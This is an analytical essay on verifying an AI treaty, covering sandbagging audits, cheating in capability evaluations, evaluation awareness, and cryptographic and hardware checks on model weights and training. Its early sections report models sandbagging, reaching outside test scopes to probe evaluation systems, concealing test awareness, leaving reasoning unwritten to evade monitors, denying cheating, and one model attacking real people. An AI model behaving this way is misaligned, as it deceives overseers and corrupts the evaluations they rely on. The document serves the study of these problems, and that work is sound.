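Research on sandbagging in AI models is a few years old. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) credits van der Weij and colleagues with defining it for capability evaluations. Their experiments showed that models could underperform on dangerous-capability tests while doing as well as before on general ones. In 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models, which researchers train to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a particular string. Since the researchers know the password, they can confirm that the ability is still there and measure how well other methods recover it. A few correct demonstrations were often enough to recover the ability. Hofstätter and colleagues later found locked models whose hidden ability could be recovered only by fine-tuning.

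Most of this work tested whether evaluators could recover a hidden ability. An inspector also has to avoid accusing honest developers. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a UK AISI study with co-authors at Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, tested both skills together. A red team of three or four people prepared the models, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tests, while a referee enforced the rules.

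The teams began with a trial game on five simple models. The blue team caught one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the three honest models. The red team then made five harder models for the final game. Two were sandbaggers, one underperforming on many tests and the other only on hacking tasks. The other three were honest, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning, to attract suspicion.

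The blue team had the models' weights and a weaker model that it knew to be honest. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It caught the narrow sandbagger, missed the broad one and accused all three honest models. Its report recommended deploying only the broad sandbagger. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It caught the broad sandbagger and cleared one honest model, but it became less sure about the narrow sandbagger and dropped that accusation, so it finished with two of the five models classified correctly.

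In a treaty inspector's terms, the blue team detected one of the two violations in each phase. It falsely flagged all three honest models in the first phase and two of the three in the second. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate general rates.

| Method | Result on the sandbagging models | Result on the honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts, partly with AI tools | Found nothing suspicious in the broad sandbagger and some signs in the narrow one | Frequent false alarms |
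| Changing the prompt | Missed the broad sandbagger; raised the narrow one's hacking score by 8 points | Similar or larger gains, even from irrelevant prompts |
| Probes of internal activity | Pointed to the broad sandbagger; failed on the narrow one | Harmless verbal habits set them off |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Recovered the full ability of both, though for the narrow one only in a check after the game | Some gains of about 10 points, and far more at tic-tac-toe |
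| Training on an answer from a different test | Helped with the broad sandbagger but not the narrow one | Some gains |

Transcript reading failed mainly because the red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a genuinely weaker model, whose mistakes look natural. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, did better. Their scores for the broad sandbagger were strongly elevated across many tests, but the blue team did not trust them because it could see that certain habits of speech were causing false positives and had no clean way to correct for this.

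One false alarm is particularly relevant to a treaty. The red team padded a copy of the blue team's own trusted reference model to make it look larger. The blue team gave a 95 per cent probability that this honest model was sandbagging, because it expected a large model to do better. (Taylor and colleagues suspect that the blue team overstated its probabilities because winning the game required confident verdicts.) A treaty inspector who knew how much compute went into a model could easily make the same mistake, since some large models perform poorly without sandbagging.

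Training was the most effective method. Training on one correct answer to a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance, and the study recommends that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging. It was less reliable for proving that a model had sandbagged. On the hacking test, training raised the narrow sandbagger's score by 36 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so most of the gain from training was not evidence of a hidden skill.

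A treaty could avoid part of this problem by defining its limit as what a model can do after an agreed amount of fine-tuning. The inspector would then not have to prove that anyone hid anything. This definition also makes sense because anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model after the inspectors leave. But the inspector would need correct examples of the forbidden task, which for a weapons skill would be dangerous documents. The inspector would also have to guess the right task, since training on a different one did not expose the narrow sandbagger.

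### Scores that are too high

Success on a test proves an ability only if the model really did the task. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined how often models cheated in the institute's cyber evaluations. In these tests, a model has to hack within a set scope to find a "flag", a sequence of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer environment. UK AISI counted it as cheating when a model left that scope or broke the rules. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the test and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

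Every model in the study tried to cheat at least some of the time without being prompted. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, so UK AISI suspects that the details of a developer's training methods matter a great deal. In the most striking case, the institute's staff had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

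When asked about their conduct, the models did not consistently admit to cheating attempts, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning, or chain of thought, often contained nothing about the cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway.

UK AISI therefore used another language model to examine the full record of each run, checked that monitor against cheating cases that staff had found by hand, and treated the monitor's counts as lower bounds. The institute also manually reviews transcripts for every capability result it publishes. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in its published results, though this covers only cheating that its staff can recognise.

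METR had more trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had tested on the same software. In one task it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. Because of this, METR (2026) obtained three very different results from the same runs:

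| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and METR does not regard any of them as robust. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based largely on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend.

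If a treaty set its limit at, say, 50 hours, one party could cite these runs as proof of a violation and the other as proof of compliance. The parties would have to agree in advance on how to score rule-breaking, and they could still disagree about which runs broke the rules. Someone would have to read the transcripts, which UK AISI says already slows its work and can, at worst, invalidate a result.

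Written reasoning will probably give these readers less help over time. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

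### Models that recognise a test

Current models are fairly good at telling a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked which were which. Answers were scored by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect recognition. The newest model from each of the three closed-model companies did better than its predecessors. A poor choice of question could lower a model's score by up to 0.08.

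Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their scores measure what a model can recognise but not how often it thinks about the matter unprompted. In UK AISI's pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 per cent of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to 凤凰网科技, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

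Models do not always say when they recognise a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports UK AISI's results for an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72 per cent of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11 per cent of interactions. An evaluator who counted only disclosures would have wrongly concluded that awareness was falling.

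A model can also recognise a test without acting on it. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic found that awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave almost no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the audit results for the change.

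Experiments disagree about how much test awareness changes a model's behaviour. When Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, removed signs of test awareness from a model's reasoning, covert harmful behaviour increased. Adding such signs reduced it (Hobbhahn, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, 2025). But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. Such models' ability to recognise tests may also be shallow. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that it dropped sharply when researchers separated a prompt's format from its context. These results may not apply to the strongest closed models, where measured awareness is currently highest.

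Believing that it is being tested can make a model behave worse as well as better. During a UK AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better in this kind of test because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation.

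All of this affects tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. A behaviour test measures what a model would choose to do when nobody is checking. A model that recognises the test can choose differently, and behaving well takes no special skill. An ability test measures what the model can do at its best, and recognising the test does not help it design a working exploit unless it uses that knowledge to cheat. Recognising the test would make the score too low only if the model also had some reason to fail. Models also seem to react more to safety evaluations than to capability evaluations, according to work by Li and colleagues cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026).

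Behaviour tests have already run into this limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. This gives treaty drafters some reason to prefer limits on what models can do over rules about how they behave. A ban on models that can design a pathogen is hard to check, but checking a requirement that models never resist human control would depend on the tests that a model's awareness of being tested undermines most.

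### When the supplier is hiding something

The institutes have studied concealment by models far more than by the people who supply them. When a model misleads its testers, the developer usually wants to help the testers. It can provide the weights, training records and reasoning logs, and it has its own reasons to want the problem fixed. When a state is hiding a violation, those records come from the state under suspicion.

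*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI report, draws on interviews with 25 experts and identifies more than twenty ways in which the oversight of AI systems could degrade. One is evaluation gaming, in which a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour. The report says this already threatens the validity of some alignment audits. Other prominent examples include models that stop reasoning in readable text and models that store memories in formats people cannot read. A dishonest government could exploit any of these, but the institutes' attention has been elsewhere, and the report addresses its recommendations largely to developers who want oversight to work.

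METR's assessments show how much evaluators depend on that goodwill. Its assessment of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 rested primarily on background trends and information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR (2026) also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR (2026) disclosed in November that Anthropic had the same opportunity with the assessment of Mythos 5.2. When METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A treaty inspector working under these terms could not issue a finding of compliance.

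UK AISI's audit game comes closest to the treaty case, because the red team trained its models to deceive the auditors. Taylor and colleagues say that this represents a malicious developer, and that accidental sandbagging may be easier to detect. The game was easier for the auditors than a treaty dispute would be in at least two ways. The blue team could be sure that it had the right models, whereas a state might submit a different model from the one it uses. The red team was also not allowed to train against white-box methods, which examine a model's internal activity. It could add habits that it hoped would confuse these methods, but it could not keep training a model until the methods stopped working.

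A state would have no such restriction and could adapt to any method it knew about. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested one detector against an adaptive opponent, and its accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.560 after two rounds, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another type of detector, which did not face the adaptive opponent, flagged 99 per cent of examples from harmless fine-tuned models. The experiment used small models and mathematics problems. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges that knowing how sandbagging works helps an auditor uncover it but also helps a bad actor build a version that resists being uncovered.

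Keeping the detectors secret would protect them for a while, but it fits badly with a treaty because states normally want to know what inspectors will do to their most valuable property before they consent, and they will not accept an accusation based on a method they cannot examine. A verifier might disclose the general method and keep the exact test questions secret, as schools do with examinations. This would work better for fine-tuning than for probes. A developer who knows about a probe can train directly against it, but to defeat all fine-tuning, the developer would have to put the model's hidden skill out of reach of anyone who wanted to restore it. Researchers have not shown how hard that would be for a well-funded state. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

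Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals to counter evaluation awareness that the model does not put into words, and that without this access governments may soon be unable to verify rigorous claims about loss of control. The methods for examining internals are still immature, and *Loss of Oversight* calls them a promising backstop that cannot yet make up for losses elsewhere. Anthropic has the fullest access to Mythos 5, yet its *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and more evaluation awareness, than the company believes.

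Manual review is the most established of the institutes' methods, and it is much better at checking successes than failures. A reader with enough time and expertise can usually find evidence of cheating in the transcript, but if a model convincingly imitates a weaker one, the transcript shows only ordinary mistakes. The institutes' reviewers could therefore help a verifier check that an accusation was sound, but they would be much less useful for confirming that a state had nothing to hide. To confirm that, the verifier would have to fine-tune the model, which requires either the weights or a way to train the model while the state keeps them.

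## Methods for proving that a declared model is genuine

Before an inspector fine-tunes or questions a state's model, the verifier has to establish that the state has not substituted a weaker one. This requires evidence that the weights under test came from the declared training run and that the copies in use have the same weights.

### A fingerprint of the weights

Most proposals start with a cryptographic commitment, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes as a short fingerprint that locks a large piece of data. In the simplest version, the operator runs the file of weights through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and gives the string to the verifier. Nobody can work back from the string to the weights. Changing one weight produces a completely different string, and there is no known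 practical way to make a second file with the same string. When the state later submits a model for testing, the verifier has the file hashed again and compares the two strings.

An operator who owns the machine that computes a model's hash can make it display the expected string, whatever model the machine contains. Scher and Thiergart therefore think hash matching is unlikely to be secure without protected hardware. In 2024 they estimated that a usable version was one to four years away.

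Exact matching is also awkward for honest developers, who often change a model between outside testing and release, because even a harmless change breaks the match. Scher and Thiergart suggest a cryptographically secured audit trail of model versions, which could show that the released model differs from the tested one by only a few changes. But a small change to the weights can greatly change what a model can do, as fine-tuning did in UK AISI's audit game.

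A commitment also does not prove where the weights came from. A state could commit to a decoy on the first day and submit the same decoy every year, and it would match the commitment each time.

### Shavit's snapshots

The best-known scheme for tying weights to a training run comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a large language model of the time). It has five main steps:

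1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software pauses the chip, copies the part of the model's weights in its memory and stores a hash of the copy where the operator cannot alter it. The operator keeps the copy itself.
2. The operator also keeps a transcript of each training run, which consists of the settings, the training data in order of use and full sets of weights saved along the way. The verifier receives only hashes of these.
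3. Inspectors choose chips at random from an ownership register, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For every hash, the operator must produce the transcript of a run that would have led to that snapshot.
5. The two sides check the transcript on a computing cluster they both trust. They can then test the resulting model or search its training data for forbidden material.

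The snapshots have to occur at random times because an operator who knew the schedule could load different weights just before each one. If a state secretly trained a second model on registered chips, some of those chips would hold hashes that match none of its declared training runs.

Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would need to examine. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100 chips and each saves a snapshot every ten days on average. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run of about 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end, inspectors would need to examine about 770 chips a year. The 90 per cent figure holds only for runs that reach twice the threshold, because early snapshots from a run are not incriminating. For a world with ten million faster chips, Shavit estimated 232,000 examinations a year and about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.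 A lower threshold would require more inspectors, and the same arithmetic gives about 2,300 at the 10^24 FLOP cap in MIRI's draft treaty.

Shavit presented this as a design with open problems, several of them serious. The chip's software cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would need an exemption. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. An owner with unlimited physical access can probably defeat a chip's protections, so the scheme relies on inspectors finding the damage afterwards. The hardest problem, in step 5, is that the operator may have invented the transcript.

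### Re-running part of the training

A dishonest developer could easily invent a crude training transcript by declaring that training began with the finished weights (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*). One remedy is to require every run to start from random weights that a public procedure generates from a short seed, so that the verifier can regenerate them. Another is to make the operator commit to the data and settings before training starts, but this does not suit reinforcement learning in which the model produces its own training data as it goes.

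Repeating the whole run would expose most false transcripts but would take as much computation as the original. Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, repeats only parts of the run. The verifier picks two neighbouring sets of saved weights, loads the first, trains it on the data that the transcript lists for that stretch and checks whether the result is close to the second. Short stretches suit this check because, according to *SciCheck* (2026), a few steps from a fixed starting point are reproducible apart from small rounding differences, while two complete runs of the same procedure from different random starting points end with different and equally valid weights.

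If a fraction p of the segments are false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 5 per cent of segments are false, the chance that 60 independent checks catch at least one is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. Sixty checks do about as well on a run of a million segments as on one of ten thousand, but the verifier needs many more when the share of false segments is smaller. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives the example of an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand. In that case the verifier needs 3,200 checks to reach 96 per cent.

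The formula also assumes that re-running a false segment always exposes it. If it did so only half the time, the 60 checks would catch the operator about 78 per cent of the time. A clever forger would also keep the number of false segments very low. Baker and colleagues discuss transcripts that join pieces of different genuine runs, so that only the joins are false. With one false join among 10,000 segments, 60 random checks would have a 0.6 per cent chance of including it. They recommend supplementing the re-runs, which need a lot of computation, with less demanding tests on every segment. One such test relies on the fact that models tend to remember the data they saw most recently, and another looks for sudden jumps in the weights. These tests are rules of thumb, and researchers have already found ways to fool the original proof-of-learning test. Shavit suggests that verifiers keep a secret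 collection of tests, as the IAEA does with some of its methods, though states would probably object, as they would to secret sandbagging detectors.

The re-runs must happen somewhere the operator is willing to bring its weights. Baker and colleagues propose a trusted cluster that the two sides control jointly. The verifier supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust their results. The operator's side controls the surrounding room, its cables and everyone who leaves it, so that little information beyond the verdict gets out. The room might need metal shielding to block radio signals. This is mostly ordinary physical security, but no AI institute has had to provide it against a hostile intelligence service.

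The most advanced demonstration of partial re-running in 2026 was designed to let machine-learning researchers trust each other's results, rather than to verify treaties. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a fingerprint of the weights, the data and the state of the training software at every update, chain these records so that nobody can remove one unnoticed, and replay 1 per cent of the updates. They tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. On the largest, it lengthened training by at most 19 per cent. It detected added, removed and substituted training data almost every time once the amount was large enough to matter. They also tried to alter a finished model without changing its fingerprint, but could not make a meaningful change undetected.

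These results make the computation needed for re-running look like a much smaller obstacle than it did in 2023. They do less to solve the problem of trust. In the fast version of the system, a disguised program on the developer's own computer signs the records, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge or modify it. That assumption may be reasonable for an academic leaderboard, but a state's intelligence service could assign a large team to breaking that one program.

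### Honest re-runs that disagree

A re-run may differ from the original even when nobody has cheated, because computers round numbers as they calculate and different chips add them up in different orders. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which Nvidia's A100 chip returns the correct answer, 0.002, but its L40S chip returns 0. Over a long run, such differences accumulate until the two sets of weights no longer match.

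A verifier therefore has to decide how much difference to tolerate. A strict limit causes more false alarms, while a generous one makes cheating harder to detect because an operator can hide small changes within it. Baker and colleagues report that in some training experiments the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating, but these experiments did not include every kind of attack.

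Removing the differences would be better. Badash and colleagues ran test calculations to find out exactly how Nvidia's chips round and add, then wrote software that does the same on an ordinary processor. Across three generations of chips, it reproduced every matrix multiplication they tried, bit for bit. An auditor needs to know only which chip did the original work. This could help a US–China verifier considerably, since the trusted cluster would not need the same chips as the inspected data centre. But the method covers only matrix multiplication, which is the largest part of training but not all of it. It also suits short segments, because ordinary processors are far slower at this work. Developers can also make their own software repeatable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in April 2026 published software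 that does this for a large commercial model, reportedly with little loss of speed.

### Testing inside a sealed machine

Confidential computing can let a verifier test a model without seeing it. The test runs in a protected area of a chip, or group of chips, that even the computer's owner cannot read. The two sides first inspect the test program and agree on it. The operator then submits its encrypted weights, and the verifier submits its test questions. The hardware checks that it has loaded the agreed program, runs it, releases the result and signs a statement identifying the program and weights it used. Neither side sees what the other submitted. If each test outputs only "pass" or "fail", a thousand tests reveal at most 1,000 bits (125 bytes) about the model, while a large model can occupy a terabyte.

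The signed statement can contain the hash of the weights. If the same kind of hardware also runs the model in daily use, an inspector can compare the two hashes and establish the second of the two links. (A later section deals with checks on models that are already serving users.)

This method is the closest in this section to the institutes' own work. Baker and colleagues report that UK AISI has piloted confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a similar system that runs safety benchmarks inside protected hardware and publishes the signed results in a register that users of the model can consult. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart reported that Nvidia's version of this protection worked only on a single chip, which is too little for a frontier model. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also encrypt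 the links between chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classed protected hardware for governance as still requiring research and development. Companies designed confidential computing mainly for cloud customers who do not want the cloud provider to read their data. In 2025, researchers disclosed two practical attacks that extracted secrets from protected machines. Both required physical access, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that computers in tightly guarded data centres are safer from such attacks. This protection is useful when the party guarding the data centre is trusted, but under a treaty that party is the one under suspicion. Research prototypes often do not address this problem. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for certifying the properties of large models, assumes that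 the Nvidia chip is trustworthy and excludes physical attacks.

China would also have to trust that an American company had put no back door in its chips, and the United States would have the same worry about Chinese chips. Baker and colleagues note that manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A verifier can avoid some of these problems by bringing the model to a few well-guarded machines in the trusted cluster rather than relying on protection inside every chip.

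The sealed machine also makes some of the institutes' best methods harder to use. Elicitation and fine-tuning involve a lot of trial and error, but if both sides must approve every program in advance, evaluators have to wait before trying each new idea. A machine that releases only "pass" or "fail" would also hide the transcripts that reviewers read to catch cheating. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting inspectors work inside a data centre that both sides trust, or having the two states jointly build an AI system to do the testing. The first option exposes more secrets to people, and the second requires both states to trust another AI model.

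### The comparison with warhead inspection

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar conflict. The radiation from a warhead reveals details of its design, so its owner does not want foreign inspectors to measure it, but without a measurement they cannot tell the warhead from a dummy. An information barrier is a sealed instrument that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such equipment between 1996 and 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype together.

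Warhead designers distinguish two kinds of check, both with counterparts in AI. An attribute check tests whether an object has certain properties, such as more than an agreed mass of plutonium, just as a capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a certain thing. A template check compares the object with a reference warhead, and hash matching similarly compares a model with a committed file. Template checks have the same weakness as commitments, since somebody must first show that the reference is genuine. Inspectors could choose the reference warhead at random from missiles on active duty, because a state is unlikely to arm those missiles with dummies. For AI, they could take the reference copy from a system that the state visibly depends on.

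The analogy is less helpful on whether both sides can trust the instrument. A radiation detector can use electronics simple enough for both sides to take apart and understand, whereas a modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors. A model is also harder to measure than plutonium, because it may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, while plutonium emits the same radiation whoever measures it.

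### Devices on the cables

A verifier that does not trust the chips can monitor them from outside. Some researchers measure the chips' electrical current, mainly to detect undeclared work, as in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). Network taps copy some of the data sent over the cables, so the verifier can later check whether it fits the declared training run.

A tap would be most informative between individual chips, but Baker and colleagues consider tapping those connections very difficult because they are extremely fast and partly proprietary. Taps between servers are more practical, but even there a single tap could fill a one-terabyte disk in about ten seconds, so it would have to save random samples. Nobody has yet worked out how to show from such samples that a cluster ran the declared program and nothing else.

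*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a simpler position, the edge of the data centre, where a device would hash everything that enters or leaves. The operator would store the data, and the verifier could later pick any hash and demand that the matching data be replayed in a secure facility. Glass-fibre splitters would give each side its own copy of the signals, so the operator could confirm that only hashes reached the verifier, and the verifier could confirm that the hashes were correct, without either having to trust the other's processors.

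The device would not prevent a secret training run inside the building, but it would make it hard to get the results out. The main remaining leak is through the model's own answers. Because re-runs tolerate slight variations, an operator could hide data in them. In the worst case, an operator with a cluster of 200,000 chips could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Perfectly repeatable computation would close most of this gap. The designers had not built the device by mid-2026, but they thought a small team of engineers could demonstrate it in a few months. A software simulation of one part ran at 39 million bits a second, compared with 100 billion on a typical data-centre link.

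### Proof without trusted hardware

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust anybody's chips. The operator performs a calculation and produces a short mathematical proof that it did so correctly, using weights that match an earlier commitment. Anyone can check the proof in seconds without learning the weights. In principle, a state could prove that its committed model gave certain answers to an inspector's questions, or that a given training step led from one set of weights to the next.

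The obstacle is the work of producing the proof. Xia and colleagues collected reported costs from different systems, which used different settings and so allow only a rough comparison (a token is a word or part of a word):

| What the operator proves | Size of model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One pass of 2,048 tokens through the model | 13 billion weights | 13 minutes on one A100 chip |
| One step of a light form of fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 minutes on one A100 |
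| Main operations of an audit on 512 tokens the auditor chose | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds on one A100 |
| Generated text | 124 million weights | Up to 174 tokens a minute on an ordinary server |

Proving a fine-tuning step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. Running a thousand steps would take a few minutes, but proving them would take one and a half to three days. If the same ratio held for a full training run of 10^25 FLOP, which takes 29 days on 10,000 chips, an operator would need ten million chips to prove it in the same time. Proving a complete frontier training run is therefore infeasible at current proving speeds.

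The audit in the third row is more promising for a treaty, because the computation it requires does not depend on how long training lasted. The operator proves only that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor selects. The computation needed for such proofs may also be falling quickly. In August 2026, the company Attestable announced that it could prove 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights on one H100. But noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* pointed out that the company had not said which proof system it used. For a treaty, this omission matters more than the speed, since both states would need to examine the system before trusting its proofs.

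A valid proof covers only the calculation the parties wrote down. The systems Xia and colleagues measured first convert a model's weights to simpler numbers, so the parties would have to agree that the converted model counts as the same one.

### Evaluators and security engineers

The institutes could contribute most to the testing inside the sealed machine. This work includes writing test programs that both governments can read and approve, deciding how much fine-tuning the rules should allow, and determining what a result means. Evaluators already do versions of these tasks. They also build isolated test environments, though usually to contain the model. A verifier's environment must also protect the operator's weights from the inspectors and the inspectors' questions from the operator, even if one of them is trying to break in.

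Most of the remaining work belongs to other professions. Chip designers would have to build the random snapshots into hardware, cryptographers would have to show that transcripts are hard to forge, and physical-security specialists would have to seal the cluster and search for tampering. Baker and colleagues suggest that the institutes could fund research and join pilot projects, and that NIST could run a contest to attack the proposed designs. *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that purpose-built verification devices and a data centre that both sides have checked could make rules on AI in data centres verifiable within a few years, if governments make a serious effort.

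A government that needed a method sooner could send inspectors to watch the developer's staff run the tests, an option Scher and Thiergart list as a fallback. Evaluators from the institutes could do this now. They would see a good deal of secret code but would still have to trust the developer's claim that the model being tested came from the declared training run.

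## Experiments on detecting undeclared training

Confirming that a declared model is genuine does not reveal training runs that the operator never declared. The verifier has to look for these runs in both known data centres (subgoal 2.A) and unknown ones (subgoal 2.B). Capability testing involves no comparable search. An inspector looking for undeclared training may have only electricity meter readings, some delivery records and the owner's claim that the building is being used to serve customers.

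In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to work out what chips were doing from their power consumption if a state was trying to disguise it. Experiments in 2026 have made this look more feasible, although none measured more than eight chips at once.

### Why training and inference draw power differently

A model that answers a question performs only a forward pass, which turns an input into an output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, and an optimiser update, which makes the changes. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, regard this extra computation as unavoidable, however the training is disguised.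 An operator can spread the energy it uses over a longer period or reduce it by training less, but cannot eliminate it.

The optimiser update leaves a different trace, a brief dip in power draw, because the chip spends most of the update moving numbers in and out of memory.

Large training runs also follow a regular cycle, in which thousands of chips calculate at the same time, exchange their results, wait for the slowest chip and start again. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that this cycle repeats about once a second and that power draw falls by roughly 30 per cent during the exchange. Inference usually has no common cycle, because requests arrive at irregular times and servers keep adding new ones and removing finished ones. It does have two distinct phases, though. Reading a prompt keeps a chip calculating hard, while generating the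 answer depends more on the speed of its memory.

### Sensors on the chip and on its power cable

Once a second, Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine measurements that Nvidia chips already make, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. These measurements reveal nothing about a model's weights or data. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, using one to eight chips per run. Their classifier, which takes a vote among 400 decision trees, distinguished training from all other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy.

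They then tried to defeat the classifier over five rounds, each time devising new ways of disguising training and retraining the classifier on the results. To see how it would handle an unanticipated disguise, they left one family of disguises out of its training data and tested it on that family. Its accuracy averaged 95.2 per cent on disguises designed without looking inside the classifier. On groups of chips, it caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training, because the exchanges of data between chips gave extra clues.

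Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent when the evader had studied the internals of an earlier version of the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier. Under a treaty, evaders might normally have this knowledge, since states would object to secret detectors here too.

The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the 30-second windows in which no training took place. A day has 2,880 such windows, so an honest operator could expect around 88 false flags per chip per day if the errors were evenly spread. A verifier would have to wait for a pattern of flags before raising an alarm.

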